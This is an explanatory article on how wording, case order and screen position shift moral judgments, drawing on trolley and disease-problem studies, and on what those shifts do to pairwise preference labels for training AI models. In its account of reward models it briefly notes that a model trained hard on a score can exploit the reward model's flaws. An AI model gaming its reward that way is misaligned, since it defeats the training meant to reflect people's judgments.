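# Framing, order and wording effects in moral judgment, and what they do to pairwise preference labels

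## What is a moral framing effect, and what does a pairwise preference label record?

A moral framing effect is a change in a person's moral judgment of a case caused by how the case is presented rather than by the facts of the case. The idea goes back to the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who showed around 1981 that people choose differently between the same options when the description changes. Later researchers found similar shifts in judgments of right and wrong, and philosophers have argued about whether to trust moral intuitions that change so easily.

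Developers of AI assistants train language models (programs that produce text by predicting what comes next) partly on human judgments about which of two answers is better. Many of those judgments are at least partly moral, such as whether an answer about euthanasia is fair or whether a piece of advice would hurt a third person. If a verdict depends on how the question is worded, the training data may also reflect the effect of that wording.

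### Wording, order and position

*Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) pools the results of many earlier experiments. It defines moral framing effects broadly, to include effects of the judge's surroundings, such as a bad smell in the room, as well as effects of how the options are presented. Presentation is the bigger worry for preference labels, because smells differ from room to room but everyone who gets the same screen gets the same presentation.

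A *wording effect* is a change in the verdict caused by the choice of words. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley is heading for five workmen, and a bystander can pull a lever to send it down a side track where one person stands. Demaree-Cotton (2014) recounts in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?* that people agree more readily with pulling the lever when it is described as saving the five than when it is described as killing the one. Both versions make clear that five will live and one will die. Psychologists use the term *valence framing* when two wordings describe the same outcome positively and negatively, as lives saved or lives lost.

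An *order effect* is a change in a person's verdict on a case caused by the cases they judged before it. Demaree-Cotton describes a 1996 experiment by Jonathan Haidt and Jonathan Baron about a man who lies to a buyer about a defect in the car he is selling. Participants judged the lie three times, with the buyer as a stranger, an acquaintance and a friend. Among those who began with the stranger, 88% rated the lie to the friend as worse than the lie to the stranger, compared with 66% of those who began with the friend.

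A *position effect* is a tendency to choose an option because of where it appears on the screen. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. Someone with a slight bias towards the left side of the screen would pick the left-hand patient a little too often. The experimenters randomised the sides each time so that participants would not recognise repeated cases. This also keeps the bias from always favouring the same patient. *Counterbalancing* is stricter because the experimenter shows each arrangement equally often, so the effect of position, order or wording either cancels out or can be measured.

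All of these definitions assume that the two presentations describe the same case. Some critics deny this for particular pairs of wordings, arguing that "200 will be saved" can tell a listener something that "400 will die" does not. McDonald and colleagues reply that critics would have to make that argument separately for each pair, and that it does not change the measured size of a shift.

### How experimenters measure the shift

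Most experiments on framing use a *between-subjects* design. One group reads the first wording, another reads the second, and the experimenter compares their answers. In a *within-subjects* design, each person answers under both wordings, usually with a gap between the two. Of the 109 articles that McDonald and colleagues pooled, 86 compared separate groups and only 19 tested the same people on both wordings (the design of the other four was unclear).

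Researchers use an effect size called *d* to put different experiments on one scale. Suppose people rate how acceptable it is to pull the lever, from 0 to 100. The "save" group averages 60, the "kill" group averages 50, and the ratings in each group have a standard deviation of 20. In a between-subjects design like this one, *d* is the difference in averages divided by the standard deviation, so 10/20, or 0.5. By convention, 0.2 counts as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.5 means the average person in the "save" group finds the act more acceptable than about 69% of the "kill" group do.

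In a within-subjects design, the experimenter takes the difference between each person's ratings under the two wordings, then divides the average difference by the standard deviation of those differences. If the average is again 10 points and the standard deviation is 15, d is 0.67. The wording moved the ratings by the same 10 points in both experiments, but d differs, which is why McDonald and colleagues warn against comparing d values across the two designs.

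The two designs also measure different things. In the car sale case, the gap between 88% and 66% is 22 points, and Demaree-Cotton reads it as a 22% chance that the order determined a given person's verdict. That is right only if the order moves everyone it affects in the same direction. Suppose that 34% of people would see the lie to a friend as worse only when they start with the stranger, and another 12% only when they start with the friend. The group totals would still be 88% and 66%, but the order would determine the verdict for 46% of people. A between-subjects result of this kind therefore gives only a range, here 22% to 46%. McDonald and colleagues make a related objection to Demaree-Cotton's inference, that it hides differences between people in how easily a frame moves them. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, argue more generally that between-subjects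 designs alone cannot give an accurate estimate of how far moral framing effects extend.

### How a preference label comes about

Suppose a user asks an AI assistant which of two programmes a government should adopt to fight a disease that will otherwise kill 600 people. The government can afford only one. Under the first, 200 people will be saved. Under the second, there is a one-in-three chance that all 600 will be saved and a two-in-three chance that nobody will.

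The developer has the language model write two answers to this prompt. Answer A recommends the certain programme and Answer B recommends the gamble. A *rater*, a person paid or asked to judge answers, sees them side by side and picks the better one. The recorded pick is a *preference label*.

The user could have asked the same question in terms of deaths. Under the first programme, 400 people will die; under the second, there is a one-in-three chance that nobody will die and a two-in-three chance that 600 will. The outcomes are the same as in the "saved" wording, since saving 200 of 600 people leaves 400 dead. The gamble also saves 200 people on average. This case is adapted from one by Tversky and Kahneman, in which 72% of people favoured the certain programme under the "saved" wording and 22% under the "die" wording.

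Unlike their participants, who chose a programme, a rater chooses an answer, and may prefer Answer B because it explains the odds more clearly, whatever they think of the gamble. Psychologists call it *joint evaluation* when a person judges options together and *separate evaluation* when a person judges them one at a time. The rater evaluates the two answers jointly but sees only one wording of the prompt, so they aren't shown that the user could have worded it the other way.

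*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey written for statisticians, describes how preference labels are usually used to train a language model. Developers start with a model that has learned to predict text and first train it on good answers written by people. Writing ideal answers is slow, and for qualities such as tone or harmlessness there is often no single right answer. Comparing two answers is much easier, so the developers collect comparisons next. They use these to train a *reward model*, which takes a prompt and an answer and produces a single number, the score. (It is often a language model whose last layer has been replaced with one that produces a number instead of a word.) Finally, the developers adjust the language model so that its answers score higher, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. The penalty is there because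 a language model trained hard to raise the score can end up exploiting the reward model's flaws.

Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the pairs, a method known as direct preference optimization. Either way, each training example consists of a prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected answer. The trained model then answers questions that no rater saw, and a leaning in the labels can affect those answers too.

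### Who supplies the labels now

Human raters no longer supply all of the labels. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) describes two substitutes. An AI model can compare the answers using a written set of principles, often called a constitution. Or, where a program can check the result, as with a mathematical solution or a piece of code, developers can reward correct answers without using preferences. No program can check which option a government ought to adopt in the disease question, so a person or an AI model still has to judge the answers.

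In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) put the cost of a human-labelled example at about $1.30 and the cost of a synthetic one, in which AI generates both the conversation and the label, at one to two cents. With equal budgets, models trained on the synthetic data were at least as helpful as models trained on any of three human datasets. Human data gave better results for two of the three models tested, but only at $13,000, more than ten times the largest synthetic budget. Another AI model did the scoring. To guard against position effects, the team had its AI judge compare every pair 32 times with the answers in random order, and kept the majority choice.

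Human labels are still in use. In the September 2026 system card for its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the AI company Anthropic lists "preference selection" among the tasks of its crowd workers, along with safety evaluation and adversarial testing. In the same document, Anthropic states that the later stages of training aim at the values in Claude's constitution. When it published a new version of that constitution in January 2026, Anthropic explained that Claude uses the text to produce training data, including rankings of possible responses. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) reports that most providers still depend heavily on human feedback and disclose little about the process. Human preference labels are therefore now one of several kinds of training data, and outsiders mostly can't see how much of each is used.

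### The Bradley–Terry formula

To get from choices to scores, developers need a rule that connects them. The usual one is the *Bradley–Terry model*. If Answer A has score a and Answer B has score b, then

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

If Answer A scores 1.5 and Answer B scores 0.5, the difference is 1, and the probability that a rater picks Answer A is 1/(1 + 0.37), or about 0.73. We would expect about 73 out of 100 raters to pick it. The probability is 0.5 when the scores are equal and about 0.88 when Answer A leads by 2.

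In training, developers start with the recorded choices and look for the scores that make those choices most probable under the formula. If 73 of 100 raters picked Answer A, the best-fitting difference between the two scores is the natural logarithm of 73/27, or about 1. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would predict the same choices as 1.5 and 0.5, because only the difference matters. Comparisons therefore can't show how good an answer is in absolute terms, as Liu and colleagues point out.

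Keswani and colleagues apply the same formula to kidney patients. They assign a weight to each feature of a patient, such as years on the waiting list, life years to be gained or number of dependent children, and add up the weighted features to get the patient's score. If two patients' scores are nearly equal, the pair counts as a hard case for the participant choosing between them.

The standard formula has no term for the side of the screen an option appeared on or for what the rater judged just before. Anything that influenced the choice therefore appears either as chance or as part of the difference between the two scores.

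### Random error and systematic shift

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that this procedure assumes that the rater has a preference between the answers, that the task captures it, and that combining the labels of raters who disagree recovers the true signal. They think these assumptions are reasonable when raters understand the criterion in the same way, hold stable views on the matter, and use an interface that doesn't distort their choices. Many labelling tasks probably meet these conditions, especially those where one answer is plainly better. The disease question is unlikely to meet them, because both answers can be competent and few raters will already have a settled view about gambling with 600 lives.

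The stored data are little help in telling the good cases from the bad. In Liu and colleagues' notation, a record consists of the prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected answer. The prompt preserves the wording that the rater read, but the position of each answer and the cases the rater had judged just before are lost unless the developer stores them separately.

*Random error* is variation with no consistent direction. A rater may misread a line, click too fast, or waver between two answers and pick one by chance. Some of this error appears when people answer the same question more than once. Keswani and colleagues measure it by *response stability*, the share of a person's repeated answers that match that person's most common answer. Someone who gives the kidney to the same patient eight times out of ten has a response stability of 0.8. Their participants changed their answer to a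 repeated case 6–20% of the time on average, although some of those changes may have been real changes of mind.

A *systematic shift* moves the responses of everyone who sees the same presentation in the same direction. Suppose, using invented figures, that 60% of raters would choose Answer A when the prompt says "saved" and 40% when it says "die", a gap that corresponds to a d of about 0.5. Averaged over the two wordings, the raters split evenly. If the developer collects labels only under the "saved" wording, the share for Answer A will usually land within ten points of 60% with 100 independent labels, and within one point with 10,000. The extra labels reduce the random error to a tenth, but the ten-point distance from an even split remains.

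The Bradley–Terry formula converts 60% into a score difference of 0.41 in favour of the certain programme. Under the "die" wording, the same raters would have produced a difference of 0.41 in favour of the gamble. A developer with only the first set of labels cannot tell this from them.

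## How much do wording and positive or negative description change moral verdicts?

Psychologists have tested the disease question far more often than any other question used to study moral framing. The first study found an effect about twice as large as later studies did.

### The disease problem

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, gave each wording to a separate group, with 152 people in the "saved" group. Most people (72%) chose the safe option when the question was about lives saved, but most (78%) chose the gamble when it was about lives lost. Tversky and Kahneman found similar reversals in choices about money, some hypothetical and some real.

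The usual explanation is prospect theory, which the same two psychologists had published in 1979. According to this theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from a starting point, and each further life gained or lost matters a little less than the one before. Suppose, for illustration, that an outcome's weight is the square root of the number of lives. Under the "saved" wording, people start from 600 deaths. Saving 200 for certain has a weight of √200, or about 14.1, while a one-in-three chance of saving 600 has a weight of √600 ÷ 3, or about 8.2, so the certain programme looks better. Under the "die" wording, people start from no deaths. Losing 400 for certain has a weight of 20, while a two-in-three chance of losing 600 has a weight of about 16.3, so the gamble looks less bad.

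Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, ran a much larger test as part of a project called Many Labs. They gave the same set of short experiments to 36 separate samples of people, 25 in the United States and 11 elsewhere. For the disease question they put the local country in place of the United States and dropped the word "Asian", which the original had used to describe the disease. The 6,271 people who answered showed the effect again, with a *d* of 0.60 compared with 1.13 in the original. If the two groups were equal in size and the choices split evenly overall, their result corresponds to a gap of about 29 percentage points. The original gap was 50. (Researchers use several formulas to turn percentages into *d*, and the formulas disagree a little, so percentage points are the safer comparison.)

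The effect was statistically significant in 86% of the samples, and no sample showed a significant effect in the opposite direction. The samples differed no more than would be expected by chance. Klein and colleagues also found no detectable difference between American and other samples, or between samples tested in laboratories and online. A developer is therefore unlikely to remove the effect by recruiting raters elsewhere. Expertise may not help either, since Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) found substantial framing effects in professional philosophers.

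Many Labs did not, however, replicate two famous priming effects, in which a cue that has nothing to do with the question influences people's answers. Earlier experiments had reported that a glimpse of the American flag made people's political views more conservative, and that a faint picture of banknotes made people more supportive of the existing social system. The philosopher Joshua Knobe draws the general contrast in the title of a 2025 blog post, *Priming Effects Are Fake, but Framing Effects Are Real*.

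All 6,271 people in Many Labs read a version of one story, which limits how far the result generalizes despite the large sample. Monin and Oppenheimer (2014) made this point in a comment on the project, *The Limits of Direct Replications and the Virtues of Stimulus Sampling*, and urged researchers to test several versions of their materials. A developer can be fairly confident that switching between "saved" and "die" will shift choices about this disease by roughly 30 points, but needs separate evidence for other moral questions.

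### Killing, saving and the words for a verdict

Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996), in *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, tested "kill" and "save" wordings of the trolley problem and similar dilemmas, in which one set of people or another had to die. Half of the participants read each wording, and those who read the "save" wording were more willing to act. A change in attitudes to risk can't explain this difference, since the outcome of pulling the lever is certain. Petrinovich and O'Neill concluded that whether such effects appear, and how strong they are, depends on the particular set of problems.

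Demaree-Cotton leaves both this experiment and the disease problem out of her survey of the evidence because they ask people to choose what to do, which she argues is different from judging whether an action is right. She also suspects that questions about choices produce larger framing effects than questions about morality. Leaving them out is fair when the subject is moral belief, but they may still be relevant to preference labels, because a rater also makes a choice, though between two answers.

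Smaller changes of wording can also have large effects. Demaree-Cotton lists an experiment in which 65% of people said it was permissible to turn the trolley when the bystander was "you", and 90% when the bystander was "John". In another, 19% said that "you" would be obliged to shoot one captive to save the others, compared with 53% for "Jim". She doubts that these are framing effects, since people know a lot about themselves and nothing about Jim. The shift would still matter to a developer, because users ask for advice about both themselves and other people.

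Experimenters can also keep the story fixed and change the verdict word. In *Wording effects in moral judgments*, O'Hara, Sinnott-Armstrong and Sinnott-Armstrong (2010) asked 740 people online to read 15 short stories, including trolley cases, lies, drunk driving and consensual incest. After each story, participants rated from 1 to 9 how much they agreed with a statement such as "turning the train was wrong". Each person saw the same adjective throughout, either "wrong", "inappropriate", "forbidden" or "blameworthy", and half of the participants saw "morally" before it.

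The differences were small. Average agreement was 5.81 for "wrong", 5.80 for "inappropriate", 5.59 for "forbidden" and 5.45 for "blameworthy". The largest gap, 0.36 points, is about a seventh of the standard deviation of ratings for a typical story. Adding "morally" lowered average agreement from 5.76 to 5.57. O'Hara and colleagues found no effect of wording for the stories about lying, about drunk driving, or about theft and public sex.

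Wording did affect judgments of harmless taboo acts and disgusting ways of eating. People agreed less that taboo acts were "blameworthy" (5.60) than that they were "wrong" (6.17). For disgusting eating, the word "morally" made the most difference, lowering agreement from 4.09 to 3.37. People may well have thought the eating was wrong as a matter of manners but not morally wrong, in which case the two questions differed in meaning.

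O'Hara and colleagues point out that none of these averages crossed the midpoint of the scale, so the wording changed the strength of the verdict but not its direction. That may not hold for individual stories. In the versions without "morally", average agreement that an act of cannibalism was "wrong" was above the midpoint of 5 in both story orders (5.79 and 5.09), while agreement that it was "blameworthy" was below it (4.71 and 4.24). These groups had fewer than 50 people each on average, so the two words may have fallen on opposite sides of the midpoint by chance. O'Hara and colleagues also warn that asking everyone about so many different situations may have hidden some effects.

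The result is mildly reassuring for people who write rater instructions, because asking whether an answer is "wrong" or "inappropriate" probably makes little difference for lies and physical harm, though it may make more for sex, food and manners. But the experiment tested only ratings of single acts, not choices between two. When a rater finds two answers nearly equal, a small change in how strongly they condemn one could change their choice.

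Opposite verdict words, such as "allow" and "forbid", are riskier. Klein and colleagues describe a 1941 survey experiment in which Donald Rugg asked Americans about speeches against democracy. When asked whether the country should allow them, 62% said no. When asked whether it should forbid them, only 46% said yes, although not allowing something amounts to forbidding it. Many Labs reported a far larger effect, with a *d* of 1.96, which would mean a gap of nearly 70 points. Rugg's gap was only 16 points, so it would be unwise to rely on the larger figure without checking how the answers were compared.

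### What 109 articles add up to

McDonald and colleagues began with 3,613 articles and kept 109, which reported 146 experiments on 49,564 people. They included only experiments that described a moral case positively to some people and negatively to others, with the same expected outcome. They converted every result to *d* and averaged the results, giving more weight to the more precise ones. The average for between-subjects experiments was 0.50 (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 0.57).

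This average covers very different effects. Sampling error could explain only about 20% of the variation between the results. In one of the team's models, the true effects had a variance of 0.10, which is a standard deviation of about 0.32. If they followed a bell curve around 0.50, 95% of them would lie between roughly −0.1 and 1.1. Some pairs of wordings would have almost no effect, or a slight effect in the opposite direction from what researchers expect, while others would have an effect as large as the one in the original disease experiment.

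McDonald and colleagues looked for features of the experiments that might explain the spread. The table gives the average *d* for each kind of between-subjects experiment, with the number of effect sizes in brackets where reported. A single experiment can contribute several effect sizes.

| Comparison | First kind | Second kind | Statistically significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original disease problem / all other cases | 0.55 (116) | 0.46 (127) | Yes (p = 0.018) |
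| Original disease problem / modified versions of it | 0.54 (116) | 0.53 (91) | No (p = 0.94) |
| Human lives at risk / no lives at risk | 0.51 (214) | 0.43 (25) | No (p = 0.15) |
| Students / non-students | 0.52 | 0.46 | No (p = 0.47) |
| In person / online | 0.50 (202) | 0.50 (31) | No (p = 0.96) |

McDonald and colleagues conclude that framing effects are as prominent when nobody's life is at stake as when lives are. But they had only 25 effect sizes from such cases, so they could easily have missed a real difference. Cases without lives at stake are probably the most like the moral questions that people bring to an AI assistant, which more often concern a broken promise or an unfair boss than a choice of who dies.

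The table also shows that most of the literature uses one story. The original disease problem and its modified versions, which might change the number of lives or replace the disease with another catastrophe, supply 207 of the 243 effect sizes (85%). The other 36 come from all other problems, including the trolley problem. The average is 0.46 for the 127 effect sizes from outside the original problem and 0.53 for the 91 of those that come from modified versions, so the remaining 36 would average a little under 0.3. This estimate is rough because it ignores the extra weight the team gave to more precise results, but it suggests that the 0.50 average mostly reflects responses to diseases and similar catastrophes.

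The disease problem may not measure moral judgment, because it asks, "Which of the two programs would you favor?" McDonald and colleagues set out to exclude experiments that asked only for a choice or a preference, but they count decisions made on behalf of other people as moral judgments. That is defensible, though Demaree-Cotton would exclude most of their data.

### Correcting for the experiments nobody published

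Journals are more likely to publish experiments that find an effect than those that don't. This *publication bias* inflates the average published effect, especially for small experiments, which reach statistical significance only if the measured effect is large.

Wickelmaier and Naumann (2020) discuss an extreme example, an experiment in which 48 people tapped with either their right or left hand while choosing between safe and risky options. Those who tapped with their right hand showed almost no framing effect. Among those who tapped with their left, 12 of 13 chose the safe option when the question was about gains, but only 3 of 12 did when it was about losses. Measured by odds ratios, the framing effect was about 30 times as large in the left-hand group as in the right-hand group. Wickelmaier and Naumann suspect that the experiment was too small to be informative and was noticed only because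 its result was statistically significant.

McDonald and colleagues looked for this bias with a *funnel plot*, which shows each result's size against its precision. Without bias, large, precise experiments should cluster near the average at the top, while small ones scatter widely and evenly to either side at the bottom. The bottom left of their plot was nearly empty, so small experiments with small effects were missing. Egger's test, a statistical check for this asymmetry, confirmed the pattern.

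They then applied *trim-and-fill*, which removes the most extreme small experiments from the crowded side until the plot is symmetrical, and finds the centre of what is left. It then puts those experiments back, adds an invented mirror image of each on the empty side, and calculates a new average. The method added 93 invented results to the 243 real ones, and the average *d* fell from 0.50 to 0.22 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.28). For a question that would otherwise split people evenly, that shrinks the gap between the two wordings from about 20 percentage points to about nine.

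The confidence interval understates the uncertainty in 0.22 because it treats the 93 results added by trim-and-fill as real data. Trim-and-fill assumes that the plot is lopsided because experiments that found small effects are missing. A plot can also be lopsided because experiments with fewer participants used stronger wordings or closer supervision and so produced larger effects, in which case the added results stand for experiments that nobody ran. The team also noticed many results lying just along the line for p = 0.05, which suggests that journals favored statistically significant results or that researchers adjusted their analyses until they reached significance. Trim-and-fill is based on a different kind of selection, in which the smallest effects go missing.

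Many Labs provides an independent check because the project reported all 36 samples regardless of the results. It found a *d* of 0.60 for the disease problem, slightly higher than the uncorrected average of about 0.55 for the same problem in published studies. If 0.60 is right for the 116 effect sizes from the original problem, the other 127 would have to average slightly below zero for the overall average to be 0.22. That is hard to believe, since 91 of them come from close variants of the problem. The correction has therefore probably gone too far for the disease problem. The 36 effect sizes from other stories have no comparable check, and their true average could be well below 0.3.

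The effect of wording on preference labels therefore depends on the prompt. If the prompt offers a choice between a sure outcome and a gamble with lives, rewording it could shift choices by 20 or 30 percentage points. For other moral prompts, a reasonable guess is around ten points, though the shift could be much smaller or larger.

### How many people change their verdict?

All of these figures compare groups, so, as in the car sale case, they give only a range for the number of individuals who would change their answer. For the disease problem the range is very wide. Let *x* be the share of people who would choose the certain programme only under "saved", and *y* the share who would choose it only under "die". The experiment shows that

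*x* − *y* = 72% − 22% = 50%

but the share of people who would change their answer is *x* + *y*. That is 50% if *y* is zero. At the other extreme, all of the 22% who chose the certain programme under "die" would have gambled under "saved", which makes *x* 72% and the total 94%.

The same problem affects experiments that find no effect. If both groups split evenly, perhaps nobody would change their answer with the other version, or perhaps everybody would, with half moving each way. When O'Hara and colleagues found no effect of the verdict word on judgments of stories about lying, they showed that the average judgment did not change, but they could not show that each person's judgment would stay the same.

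A developer who pools labels from many raters can predict the systematic shift from *x* − *y* alone, since raters who move in opposite directions cancel out in the total. The sum *x* + *y* shows how many raters reported a view about the answers that would stay the same if the wording changed.

Group results also don't show who is affected. If a wording determines 20% of verdicts, Demaree-Cotton points out, everyone might be swayed one time in five, or a fifth of people might be swayed every time and the rest never. She expects something in between, with different people vulnerable to different frames. Diederich (2022) found support for this in a series of choices based on the disease problem. The strength of the framing effect varied with people's attitudes to risk and styles of thinking, on all five scales used to measure them. If raters differ in this way, the size of the shift in a set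 of labels will depend partly on which raters supplied them, at least when there are few raters.

In 2021 Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong tested four types of moral framing effect within subjects. They concluded that the results strengthen the case against the reliability of some but not all moral judgments. They describe earlier research on moral framing as entirely between-subjects, but McDonald and colleagues found 19 articles with within-subjects experiments. The two teams probably disagree because they define moral framing effects differently.

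The average *d* in those within-subjects experiments was 0.67, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.45 to 0.89. If the individual changes followed a bell curve, about 75% of people would shift in the expected direction, compared with 50% if the wording had no effect. Many of those shifts would be tiny, and some would have happened even without a wording effect.

In *Fallible but improvable* (2026), 1,313 people each judged five pairs of morally equivalent cases on a six-point scale. In the first round, people answered the two cases differently in 62% of pairs. The average difference was about one point across all pairs, and about 1.7 points among the pairs that differed, so many people may have moved from, say, "agree" to "slightly agree" without changing sides. The differences could also come from any other feature that separates the two cases, or from the order in which people read them,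 so the 62% doesn't measure the effect of valence framing alone.

Within-subjects experiments can understate or overstate the effect of wording. Some people remember their first answer and repeat it to look consistent, which hides part of the effect. Others change their answer for reasons unrelated to the wording, which exaggerates it. Experimenters can account for these unrelated changes by showing some participants the same wording twice. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20% of people change their verdict when the wording changes and 12% change it when the wording stays the same. The new wording accounts for the eight-point difference. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) tested how stable people's verdicts are over time, which is the baseline this comparison needs.

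## Does the order of cases change the verdict, and are philosophers less affected?

Raters judge cases one after another, and an earlier case can change how they see a later one, so a developer can collect different verdicts even when the wording of every prompt stays fixed. Most of the evidence comes from pairs of trolley cases. In the most sensitive of these cases, the order effect is about as large as the effect Many Labs found from changing "saved" to "die" in the disease question. Professional philosophers also show the order effect.

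### Switch, Push and Drop

In *Switch*, *Push* and *Drop*, a bystander can save five people from a train only by causing one other person's death. In *Switch*, the usual trolley problem, the bystander diverts the train onto a side track with one person on it. In *Push*, the bystander pushes a heavy person off a footbridge into the train's path. In *Drop*, the bystander pulls a lever that opens a trap door under that person.

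Philosophers use these cases to discuss the *doctrine of double effect*, which holds that it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good end than as a side effect of pursuing it. The harm is a means in Push and Drop, where the victim's body stops the train, but a side effect in Switch. Anyone who accepts the doctrine has a reason to judge Push and Drop more harshly than Switch, and most people do judge Push more harshly.

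People judge acting in Switch more harshly when they have just judged Push. Wiegmann and Waldmann (2014), in *Transfer effects between moral dilemmas*, asked 172 people online whether the bystander should act, on a scale from 1 ("certainly no") to 6 ("certainly yes"). In their versions, the bystander could save three people, not five. Switch averaged 4.40 when it came first and 3.51, almost exactly the scale's midpoint, when it came after Push. Push averaged 2.40 when it came first and 2.45 when it came after Switch.

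Mihailov, Hannikainen and Wiegmann (2023), in *Sacrificing objects instead of persons*, repeated the experiment with 162 people. Judging Push first made Switch less acceptable (*d* = 0.60), but judging Switch first again had no significant effect on Push. Both experiments were too small to detect a slight shift reliably. In a larger experiment by Schwitzgebel and Cushman, about 700 people judged Push, and they condemned it a little less after Switch (*d* = 0.18). Order probably does affect judgments of Push, but much less than judgments of Switch.

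### Why Push changes Switch

People's desire to be consistent may explain only part of the order effect. Someone who has just said that it is wrong to kill one person to save several may feel bound to say the same about Switch. But someone who has just approved of Switch should feel a similar pressure to approve of Push, and mostly this doesn't lead people to approve of it.

Another explanation, which does account for the asymmetry, appeals to emotion. According to the psychologist Joshua Greene, the thought of pushing someone to their death triggers an automatic aversion, while Switch leaves people calm enough to count the lives. If Push comes first, the aversion lingers and affects the verdict on Switch. If Switch comes first, people start by counting lives, but Push then triggers an aversion that outweighs the count.

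Wiegmann and Waldmann propose that Push directs attention to one of two causal paths in Switch. Flipping the switch causes the rescue through one path and the death through the other. The paths are separate because, if the train broke down just after turning onto the side track, the people on the main track would still survive and nobody would die. People can therefore see Switch as saving people or as killing someone, depending on which path they attend to. Most people attend to the rescue when they read Switch on its own.

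In Push, the only path from the action to the rescue runs through the death, since nothing else stops the train. People therefore cannot trace how the rescue happens without thinking about the killing, though they can think about the killing alone. When Push comes first, it draws attention to the path from action to death, which people then notice in Switch too. When Switch comes first, it draws attention to a path from action to rescue that avoids the death, and Push has no such path. Wiegmann and Waldmann compare Switch to an ambiguous drawing of a fork, in which people count three prongs or four depending on which other drawing they have just seen.

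On this account, a judgment shifts only if the path that stands out in the earlier case also exists separately in the later one, and if people normally judge the two cases differently, since otherwise there is little room for change. To test this, Wiegmann and Waldmann invented a case called PosPush. Three people are standing on a train track, and a fourth is standing further along. If nobody intervenes, the train will kill the three, and their bodies will stop it. If a bystander pushes them out of the way, the train will go on to kill the fourth. The only path to the fourth person's death runs through the rescue of the three. The table gives the average ratings from three of their experiments.

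| Pair of cases | Case rated | Judged first | Judged second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch and Push | Switch | 4.40 | 3.51 |
| | Push | 2.40 | 2.45 |
| Switch and PosPush | Switch | 4.28 | 4.69 |
| | PosPush | 4.87 | 4.75 |
| Push and PosPush | Push | 2.08 | 2.20 |
| | PosPush | 4.27 | 4.34 |

The last pair, Push and PosPush, is the most informative. People rated the two cases about two points apart, and both involve shoving people by hand, so if lingering emotion caused order effects, we would expect the ratings to shift. Neither rating changed with the order. Ratings of Switch rose after PosPush, which also fits the causal account, but this evidence is weaker because the rise was significant only on a one-sided test (two-sided p = 0.07).

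Wiegmann and Waldmann tested whether the order of cases affects Switch only because people are less sure about it. Switch ratings sit near the middle of the scale, where they have room to move in both directions, while Push ratings sit near the bottom. Increasing the number of people saved to 1,000 raised Push ratings close to the middle and Switch ratings towards the top. If uncertainty were the explanation, order should now have affected Push instead, but Switch ratings still moved about as much as before.

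In a further experiment, order had a similar effect whether or not the two cases shared a story. The 532 participants judged cases about a burning house, a shark attack and poisonous gas in a hospital, and each story had one version built like Switch and another built like Push. In the shark story's Switch version, a bystander could make a noise that drew the shark towards a lone swimmer. In its Push version, the bystander could shoot a man on the pier so that he fell in and the shark ate him. Versions built like Switch averaged 3.87 when they came first and 3.33 when they followed one built like Push, while versions built like Push stayed near 2.6. A developer therefore can't rule out an order effect just because neighbouring prompts are about different subjects.

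### Results that none of the explanations cover

Mihailov and colleagues looked for order effects in cases that arouse less emotion. They first replaced Push with the trap door. The gap between judgments of the two cases still depended on the order, but order did not significantly change judgments of either case by itself. They count this against the emotional explanation. This is weak evidence, since we would also expect a smaller effect if emotion caused part of it.

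Mihailov and colleagues then replaced the people with teacups. In one case, a toy train is about to smash five cups, and someone can divert it towards one cup. In the other, a toy truck is about to smash five cups, and someone can stop it only by throwing a cup at it. Asked whether the person should act, participants found diverting the train less acceptable after the throwing case (*d* = 0.45), and throwing a cup more acceptable after the diverting case (*d* = 0.27). The causal account doesn't predict the second shift, because throwing the cup has the same structure as Push.

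*Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making* (2025) reports five experiments in which 1,023 people, mostly without legal training, decided pairs of life-or-death cases. In one pair, they ruled on whether a patient who wanted to die and donate his organs could lawfully end his life on hospital premises. The patient had multiple sclerosis in one case and long-term depression in the other. In the pairs that showed an order effect, order changed the verdict on only one of the two cases, as with Push and Switch. But sometimes that verdict became less like the verdict on the preceding case, which a desire for consistency can't explain. Drawing attention to the supposedly decisive facts did not produce the same shift.

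The causal account works best for trolley cases, but a developer couldn't use it to predict which way a given pair of ordinary prompts will shift each other's labels. The developer therefore can't correct the labels by subtracting a standard amount for order.

### Philosophers in the same experiments

*Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012) found order effects of similar size in philosophers, academics from other fields and people with no advanced degree, even though philosophers have often thought about these cases for years. The study used trolley cases and pairs about moral luck, such as drunk driving that happens to kill someone or to harm nobody. It also used pairs that contrasted acting with failing to act, such as snatching a life preserver from a drowning person or not offering them your own.

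Three years later, in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested several conditions that might help philosophers do better. They emailed people in American university departments and got answers from 497 with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all doctorates, and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each person judged Switch and either Push or Drop, in random order, on a scale from 1 ("extremely morally good") to 7 ("extremely morally bad").

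Across both groups, Switch averaged 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second (*d* = 0.62), so the average verdict crossed the neutral midpoint from slightly good to slightly bad. The average for Drop fell from 4.8 to 4.3 when it came second (*d* = 0.31), and the average for Push fell from 5.5 to 5.2. Because Switch moved most, order also affected whether people saw a moral difference between the cases. When Switch came first, 24% gave Push and Switch the same rating, compared with 45% when Push came first. For Drop and Switch, 46% gave the same rating when Switch came first and 70% when Drop came first.

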